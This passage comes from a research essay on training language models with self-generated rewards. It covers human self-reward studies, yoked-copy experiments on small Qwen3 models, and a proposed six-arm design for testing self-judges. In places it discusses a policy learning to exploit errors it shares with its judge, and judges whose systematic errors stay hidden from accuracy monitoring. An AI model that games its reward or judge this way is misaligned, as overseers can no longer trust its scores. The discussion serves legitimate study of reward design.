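The arithmetic gives the best policy, not the result of a training run, and Africa and Ting's experiment had no arm of this kind. Even with the remedy, a model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would do best by giving them all the same grade, about 0.1 above its average accuracy. The checks also bring in outside information, so the reward would no longer be purely self-generated.

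### A reward that nobody has to want

A reward has to matter to a person to affect what they do. Bandura suggests that the lights and scores in psychology experiments may work only because they prompt people to feel pleased with themselves. If so, telling people they got something right should have little effect when they consider the task trivial. He also reports that consequences have little or no effect when people don't notice the connection with what they did.

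The training algorithm uses a score to compute the update whether or not the model is aware of the score or has anything that corresponds to wanting it. When a score has no effect, the reason is mathematical, for example that every output in the group received the same score.

Riggs (1976), in *The Functional Role of Self-Administered Consequences*, reports results that cast doubt on the assumption that a good consequence automatically strengthens whatever came before it. REINFORCE comes close to building in that assumption. If the bracket is positive and the step is small enough, the update makes the sampled output more likely, even if the reward arrived by chance. An explanation of why self-reward fails in people may therefore not apply to a model. People and models differ less in the kind of learning that Guggenmos and colleagues propose, in which people learn from their own confidence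 without choosing to.

Where self-reward clearly works in people, it often affects how long they keep going at a task. A model doesn't decide how long to train, because the developer sets the number of updates and the number of answers per update. A result about persistence in people therefore doesn't predict whether a self-generated reward will raise a model's accuracy.

### Which human findings could carry over

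The findings about lenient standards are the most likely to apply to models, because a model can also learn how strictly to grade. Bandura describes experiments in which children who had adopted an adult's high standard for rewarding themselves later applied it to other children. He also describes an experiment by Marston in which watching someone reward themselves generously or sparingly influenced how often adults rewarded another person. A model taught to grade from lenient examples might likewise be lenient towards any author, including itself. One could test this by training two copies of a model on the same graded responses, with the marks raised for one copy, and having both grade a third model's work.

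The effects of leniency on learning are less similar. A child who sets themselves fewer problems to solve for a reward can earn it with less work. When a model judges its own outputs, adding the same amount to every score does not affect learning, because subtracting the baseline cancels the increase. Leniency does matter when a pass mark turns scores into a reward of 1 or 0.

| Pass mark out of 5 | Correct answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass | Difference |
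|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 75% | 0.20 |
| 4 | 80% | 30% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 15% | 2% | 0.13 |

In the two-answer formula, the push towards the correct answer is proportional to the difference in reward between the two answers. Lowering the pass mark from 4 to 3 cuts this push by more than half, and raising the mark to 5 instead cuts the push even more. The best standard for a model is therefore the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones, which need not be the strictest.

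Felixbrod and O'Leary found that children gradually lowered their own standards, which is a reason to check for the same drift in live self-judges but not to assume it. The children saved themselves work by lowering the standard. A live self-judge usually changes only as a side effect of learning to answer, and the change can make its judgements better or worse. Yuan and colleagues' model, for example, came to agree slightly better with human rankings over its two self-scored rounds.

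There is less reason to expect the effects of being watched to carry over to models. In people, these effects seem to depend on expecting someone else's approval or disapproval, and nothing in a REINFORCE update corresponds to wanting such approval. For example, Bandura describes an experiment in which children saw an adult hold to a strict standard and another child settle for a low one. Praise for the adult effectively cancelled the other child's influence.

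Telling a model that an expert will check its grades might still change how it grades, and researchers could test this by including that sentence in the prompt in half the runs. If the reward is the written grade and nobody actually checks, any drop in grades that the sentence causes should disappear during training, because higher grades still receive more reward. If the drop lasted, that would be evidence of something like the human effect.

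## Matched-schedule designs and a decisive test

Human studies suggest where self-generated and external rewards might differ, but they can't show whether training on them produces different language models. An experiment on models has to separate several things that usually change together: who computes the score, how accurate it is, how often it is high, and whether it depends on what the learner did. Psychologists addressed a similar problem in animals with the strict form of yoking, in which one learner receives another's rewards or punishments regardless of its own behavior.

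### What yoking controls for

*Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) describes a matched-schedule experiment from 1967 with three groups of eight dogs. Dogs in the first group could end an electric shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in the second group was yoked to one in the first, so it received the same number, length and pattern of shocks, but pressing its panel did nothing. The third group got no shocks. A day later, the researchers put every dog in a box where jumping over a barrier ended the shock. The dogs from the first and third groups learned to escape, but six of the eight yoked dogs never did. Shock alone could not explain these failures, because the first group had received the same shocks.

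Maier and Seligman define control by comparing two probabilities. A learner has control over an outcome if some response $r$ changes how likely the outcome is:

$$P(\text{outcome}\mid r) \neq P(\text{outcome}\mid \text{not } r).$$

In the two-answer model of training, these two probabilities are the rates at which correct and wrong answers earn a reward, and the difference between them determines how training changes the policy. Control, or contingency, means that rewards depend on the answer given, so a reward that favours wrong answers involves as much control as one that favours right answers.

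Church (1964) objected that yoking favours the learner in control even when control has no effect. Suppose food makes half the rats livelier, so that each pellet leads to one extra press of a lever, and has no effect on the rest. Every rat presses five times anyway, and 80% of the presses by the rat in control produce a pellet. A responsive rat in control then presses 25 times and gets 20 pellets, while an unresponsive one presses 5 times and gets 4. A yoked rat gets 20 pellets or 4, depending on its partner, so it presses 25 or 9 times if it is responsive and 5 times if it isn't. With random pairing, the rats in control average 15 presses and the yoked rats 11, although no rat has learned anything about the lever. Testing more pairs would measure this difference more precisely but would not remove it.

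Maier and Seligman reply in a footnote that the objection doesn't apply to their dogs, because the yoked group is the experimental group and the other two are controls. Changing the labels does not remove the bias from the comparison between the two shocked groups. But the bias would have to be large to explain six failures out of eight.

Copies of a language model largely avoid the problem, as Schulz points out, because they are identical when the experiment begins. If the paired rats in the example had been identical, both would have been responsive or both unresponsive, and the difference of four presses would have disappeared. The copies become different once they sample different answers, and after that the rewards depend on the state of only one of them. Schulz argues that random draws favour neither copy systematically. This is clearly true at the start but harder to be sure of later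 in training, since changes within a single animal over time can also bias a yoked experiment. Fixing both the answers and the rewards in advance removes this doubt.

### A learner that never acts

Giving two learners the same experience can also change more than a researcher intends. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained pairs of agents on Atari video games. In each pair, an active agent chose the moves, and a passive agent with the same design learned from the same recorded moves and rewards in the same order. The passive agent generally played much worse.

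In a second version, the researchers trained one agent for a while, copied it, and froze the original. They then trained the copy on games that the frozen original continued to play. The copy started out as good as the original, but its play quickly deteriorated in all but the easiest games, so different starting weights were not the main reason for the passive agent's poor play. Training the passive agent more on the same data made it worse.

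Ostrovski and colleagues trace the failure to moves that rarely appear in the data. Their agents use a neural network to estimate the value of each possible move. Because the network is trained mostly on the active agent's preferred moves, it has little data for estimating the others. If the active agent overrates a move, it tries the move and learns from the result, a correction the passive agent never gets. The gap shrank substantially when 10–20% of the passive agent's data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

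The game supplied the rewards for both agents, so the experiment shows what happens when a learner can't try its own actions, not what happens when the source of its rewards changes. The particular failure may not carry over to REINFORCE or GRPO, which don't estimate the value of outputs that nobody sampled. It also doesn't contradict the argument that identical updates to identical weights give identical models, because the frozen original received no updates while its copy did. But it is a good reason not to train one model on another's outputs and then attribute any difference between them to the rewards.

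### Two copies with the same rewards

Schulz ran the yoked design on copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, using a button game. The model answers A or B on each of two turns, and any reward comes after the second. Before the experiment, supervised training had taught the model to answer B then A (BA) in this game, and AB in a similar one.

In Experiment 1, each copy played the game eight times per update for 64 updates. The contingent copy received a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 after answering BA, and with probability 0.1 after any other answer. The yoked copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. Both copies also lost 0.2 whenever their answer began with B, a penalty that represented the effort of pressing a panel. Every update included the same supervised practice on the second game. Over eight pairs, the contingent copies answered BA in 4,039 of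 4,096 games. The yoked copies answered BA in 634 games and AA, which avoided the penalty, in 2,369.

Schulz then tested how fast the twins learned something new. Each twin kept only its weights, with their scale standardised, and trained for 32 updates on a version of the game with X and Y as the answers. Separate runs rewarded each of the four possible sequences. A twin's gain was its average performance during this training minus its performance beforehand, so a head start did not count as learning.

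The contingent copies gained 4.02 points more than their yoked twins (95% interval 2.76 to 5.16), where a point is one hundredth of a unit of expected reward after costs. The difference was positive in all eight pairs. It was largest when the new game rewarded the same pattern as the old one, where practice would help most. But the contingent copies also learned XX and YY faster, although they were initially slightly less likely than their twins to produce those sequences. After 16 updates, both twins performed about equally well, near the maximum, so the contingent copies' advantage was in learning speed.

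The contingent copies also had an advantage with new starting models, averaging 3.02 points across eight more small models and 3.90 across four starting versions of the larger Qwen3-1.7B. When the new game rewarded the pattern that every copy had kept practising in the second game, however, their advantage in the eight smaller models was only 0.61 points, with an interval that included zero.

A difference between twins could mean that control helped one or that its absence harmed the other. To find out which, Schulz trained *reference copies* on only the supervised practice, without reward learning. The contingent copies gained 3.81 points more than the reference copies. The yoked copies gained 0.56 points more, with an interval of −0.22 to 1.50, so any harm from lacking control was probably small. Among the original dogs, by contrast, the yoked animals did worse than those that had never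 been shocked.

Control also affected which answers the copies practised. Schulz therefore trained more copies on the contingent copies' answers, in the same order but without the game-by-game rewards. These *replay copies* gained 3.35 points over the reference copies, or 88% of the contingent copies' advantage. So most of the benefit in Experiment 1 could have come from practising consistent answers, and the experiment is only weak evidence that the link between answers and rewards matters apart from its effect on practice.

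### The same answers as well

Experiment 2 removed the difference in what the twins practiced. Schulz wrote the answers for every game in advance, and both twins trained on them in the same order. In each update, two of the eight games had the answer BA, and exactly two games earned a reward. The rewards always went to the two BA games for the contingent twin, and to two games drawn without regard to the answers for the other. There was no penalty for beginning with B.

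Subtracting the average of the other seven rewards gives a rewarded game a weight of about +0.86 (1 − 1/7) and an unrewarded game a weight of about −0.29 (−2/7). In the contingent twin, BA always gets the positive weight. In the other twin, an answer gets +0.86 a quarter of the time and −0.29 the rest of the time, so its average weight is zero. The twins therefore receive updates from the same answers and the same number of rewards, but only the contingent twin's updates consistently favor BA.

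The new task was less similar than before, with three answer options, three turns and a different prompt format. Schulz taught it by supervised training and measured the gain over the first eight updates. The probability of giving the full correct sequence rose 8.67 points more in the contingent copies (95% interval 7.71 to 9.45), and the difference was positive in all 16 pairs. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4.02 points in Experiment 1, because the task, measure and period differ.

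Chance does not plausibly explain a difference this large and consistent, but the cause is less clear. The contingent copies started the new task 2.92 points ahead. The gain excludes this head start, but a higher starting probability can also speed up later improvement. The comparison is also only between the two twins, so it cannot show whether consistent rewards helped or whether raising the probability of random, prewritten answers did harm.

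In Experiment 1, Schulz predicted the advantage on the four targets before training anything on the new game. The prediction used each copy's starting answers and its *Jacobian*, which describes how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The predictions ranged from 3.08 to 5.39 points and the results from 3.27 to 5.39. When Schulz repeated the calculation with the same Jacobian for both copies, so that only their starting answers differed, the predicted advantage nearly vanished. Earlier training had apparently changed how strongly a new update moves the model's answers, which an ordinary test of those answers would not reveal.

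### Contingency is not the source of the reward

Both experiments varied whether rewards depended on answers. In every arm, an external rule or prepared schedule set the rewards, and no copy judged its own work. A self-judge reads the output before scoring it, so a self-rewarded model is much more like the contingent copies than the yoked ones. The experiments therefore give no general reason to expect self-rewarded models to learn more slowly later.

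They might if a self-judge's scores were noisy. Schulz suggests that the less closely rewards follow a model's outputs, the less the training will speed up later learning, but the experiments test only the two extremes. Schulz also leaves open whether the rewards must follow the answers or whether any consistent push is enough. This matters for agreement rewards, which can push consistently towards a wrong answer. If consistency is enough, a model trained on its own confident mistakes might learn its next task as quickly as one trained with an answer key.

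All this evidence comes from two small models, with only some of their weights trained, on button games whose rule the models already knew. The design is still a useful template, because the same kind of matching can separate the possible effects of a self-generated reward.

### Six arms for testing the source

A direct test could start from one model and one set of mathematics problems with an answer key for evaluation, and train copies in the six arms below. The test should log whether every training answer is correct without letting this affect the reward, as Agnihotri and Kapoor did, to show how a judge's errors change as the policy changes.

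| Arm | Who writes the outputs | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|---|
| Live self-judge | The copy itself | The copy's current weights |
| Frozen self-judge | The copy itself | The starting weights |
| Matched external judge | The copy itself | An outside judge with the same accuracy and reward rate as the frozen self-judge |
| Exact replay | The live self-judge arm | The live self-judge arm's recorded scores |
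| Yoked copy | The copy itself | The live self-judge arm's scores, in the same order |
| Random reward | The copy itself | Chance, at the live self-judge arm's overall reward rate |

The exact replay checks the training setup. Its outputs, scores and starting weights are the same as the live run's, so the updates must be the same, and the trained weights should match apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic. It differs from Schulz's replay copies, which did not get the rewards. If the exact replay produces a different model, something other than the recorded scores is affecting training. For instance, the live run may also update the words of the judgement. Comparing the weights is better than comparing test scores, which can vary by nearly a point between two runs of the same test on the same model.

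Comparing the live self-judge with the frozen one shows the effect of letting the judge change. The frozen self-judge and the matched external judge make equally many mistakes of each kind, so comparing them shows whether it matters which answers the judge gets wrong. The simplest matched judge is an answer key with random errors added. Its errors don't favour any particular wrong answer, so the policy can't learn to produce an answer that reliably fools it.

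The yoked copy shows how much of the result depends on scores being based on the copy's own outputs. It must use different random numbers from its partner, or the two would write the same outputs at first and the scores would fit both. *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* describes a similar risk in teaching experiments, where support tailored to one student may happen to suit a yoked partner with the same needs.

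Yoking doesn't isolate contingency perfectly, either. *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* points out that yoked animals experience the same gaps between rewards as their partners, but no particular response consistently goes unrewarded. Likewise, the live self-judge strengthens some answers and suppresses others, and the yoked copy lacks both effects.

The yoked and random arms can differ because of how rewards cluster. Suppose every reward is 1 or 0, and the live self-judge accepts all eight outputs in 80% of groups and four of the eight in the other 20%. The overall reward rate is 90%, but only 20% of groups have reward differences to learn from. The yoked copy has the same pattern. Random rewards at the same rate would produce differences in 57% of groups, and so nearly three times as many updates.

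Each explanation of how self-generated rewards work predicts a different pattern:

| Hypothesis | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Only the judge's error rates on each prompt matter | Both self-judges and the matched external judge finish level, ahead of the yoked and random arms |
| The policy learns to exploit errors it shares with the judge | The matched external judge pulls ahead of the frozen self-judge as training continues |
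| The judge gets worse as the policy changes | The live self-judge falls behind the frozen one |
| The judge improves along with the policy | The live self-judge pulls ahead of the frozen one |
| The gains don't depend on information in the scores | The yoked and random arms do as well as the rest |
| The source matters even when outputs and scores are identical | The exact replay differs from the live self-judge arm |

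The same-scores argument already rules out the last hypothesis, so a difference there would point to a mistake in the experiment. More than one of the other hypotheses could be true, and which ones are true may change during training.

There is no known published run that yokes externally rewarded copies to a self-rewarded one, although a recent preprint could easily have been missed. Schulz cites two earlier studies that yoked one learning agent to another, including the Atari experiment, but knows of none that varied only how rewards were assigned and then measured later learning.

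### Two judges that are right 80% of the time

Matching the external judge is the hardest part of the design. Matching accuracy alone isn't enough, even on one prompt. If the policy is right 60% of the time, a judge that accepts 83% of correct answers and 25% of wrong ones is 80% accurate. So is a judge that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones. But the gap between acceptance rates is 0.58 for the first judge and 0.50 for the second, so the first pushes the policy harder towards the correct answer. The two judges also have different reward rates, since the first accepts 60% of all answers and the second 80%. For a given prompt and policy, accuracy and reward rate together determine both acceptance rates.

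Across many prompts, even this match can fail. Suppose a policy starts at 50% on every prompt and trains with one of two judges:

- *Scattered errors.* The judge makes a mistake on a random 20% of outputs, whatever the prompt.
- *Concentrated errors.* The judge is always right on 80% of prompts and always wrong on the other 20%.

Both judges are 80% accurate and accept half of the outputs at the start. With scattered errors, correct answers earn a reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 20%, so training improves every prompt. With concentrated errors, it improves four fifths of the prompts faster and drives the rest to the wrong answer. Applying the average update from the two-answer model, with a step size of 0.1 and separate training for each prompt, gives these accuracies:

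| Updates | Scattered errors | Concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 57% | 57% |
| 100 | 79% | 72% |
| 500 | 96% | 79% |
| Limit | 100% | 80% |

A researcher who stopped after 20 updates would conclude that the judges were equivalent. Later, the average reward would be misleading, because it approaches 80% with scattered errors and 100% with concentrated ones, even though the run with concentrated errors produces the worse model. Both judges remain 80% accurate throughout, so monitoring their overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

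Experiments support the distinction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* cites work by Plesner and colleagues in which training tolerated random errors, redrawn each time, on up to 15% of rewards. It also cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which consistently accepting certain wrong answers caused anything from an early plateau to collapse, depending on the pattern of errors as well as their overall rate. A self-judge's errors are probably mostly systematic, because it shares the policy's misunderstandings.

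The external judge should therefore accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as the self-judge on each prompt. A researcher could have the starting model answer each problem many times, measure both rates for the frozen self-judge, and add errors to the answer key at those rates. If the model always gets a problem right or always gets it wrong, one of the rates can't be measured, so those problems need separate treatment. A second external judge that matches only the overall rates would show how much damage comes from errors being concentrated on certain prompts.

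Testing judges on a fixed set of answers is a poor substitute for this matching. Of the four main judges in Xie and colleagues' study, the one that agreed most with GPT-4o on such a set produced the worst policy when used for training.

### How close counts as equivalent

A non-significant difference can't establish equivalence, as the tie in Speidel's experiment illustrated. To test for equivalence, researchers first choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice, and then check whether the data rule out anything larger.

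Agnihotri and Kapoor's comparison of a calibrated judge with an answer key supports equivalence within a margin of 2 points but not within 1, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.75 to +1.50 points. The usual equivalence test uses a 90% interval, which here would be roughly −1.5 to +1.3 and still too wide for a 1-point margin.

A two-point margin may be too generous. Training with the answer key raised accuracy by 4.75 points, so a method that fell 1.75 points short would lose more than a third of the benefit. The interval also reflects only the choice of test problems and leaves out variation between training runs.

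*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* handles these problems better in its comparison of weak and strong program tests. It set a margin of 1.5 points before any training data existed and trained five seeds per arm. The model trained on the stronger tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper bound of 0.75 points, so the weaker tests lowered the score by less than the margin. The paper presents this as a bound on the harm and does not claim to show that the difference is zero.

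That study's intervals imply that the difference between the arms had a standard deviation of about 0.6 to 0.8 points across seeds. If the standard deviation is 0.8 and the true difference is zero, about 8 seeds per arm would give an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within 1 point, and about 24 would give the same chance within half a point. The exact replay needs only one or two runs, but the other arms need the full number.

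Self-rewarded training probably needs more seeds than this, because some runs collapse and others don't. An average over both kinds describes neither, so researchers should also report how many runs collapsed. If none of five runs collapses, the collapse rate could still be as high as 45% at the 95% confidence level. If none of twenty does, the limit falls to 14%. The runs should also use more than one starting model, or the result may apply only to that model. Schulz dealt with this by averaging the pairs from each starting model and counting each model once.

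### How long to train and what to test afterwards

Before the runs begin, the researchers should fix the length of training and the points at which they will compare the models. If they use the answer key to choose each arm's best checkpoint, they give the self-rewarded arms outside information and may hide a later collapse. He and colleagues' most stable voting runs lasted around 1,000 updates before collapsing, so a test of 100 updates could easily miss a collapse. They should also report results separately for prompts the starting model usually got right and those it usually got wrong, because gains on one group can hide losses on the other.

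Schulz's method could then be used to compare how quickly the trained models learn something new. Every copy would keep only its weights, get a fresh optimiser, and train on the same unfamiliar task with the same external reward. Measuring gains from each copy's own starting point would separate faster learning from a higher initial score. If training with rewards that depend on the outputs helps later learning, the copies from all three judge arms should learn faster than the yoked and random copies, even if some of them reach the same accuracy on the original problems.

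The new task should come in two versions, one with rewards and one with supervised examples. A policy that has become very certain of its answers may rarely sample a different one. If the correct answer to a new problem has a probability of 0.1%, a group of eight samples will include it less than 1% of the time, so the policy will almost never receive a reward for it. Supervised training avoids this problem by showing the model the correct answer. If a self-rewarded copy learned slowly only in the version with rewards, the likely cause would be a loss of variety in its outputs, which is a different problem from the one Schulz studied.
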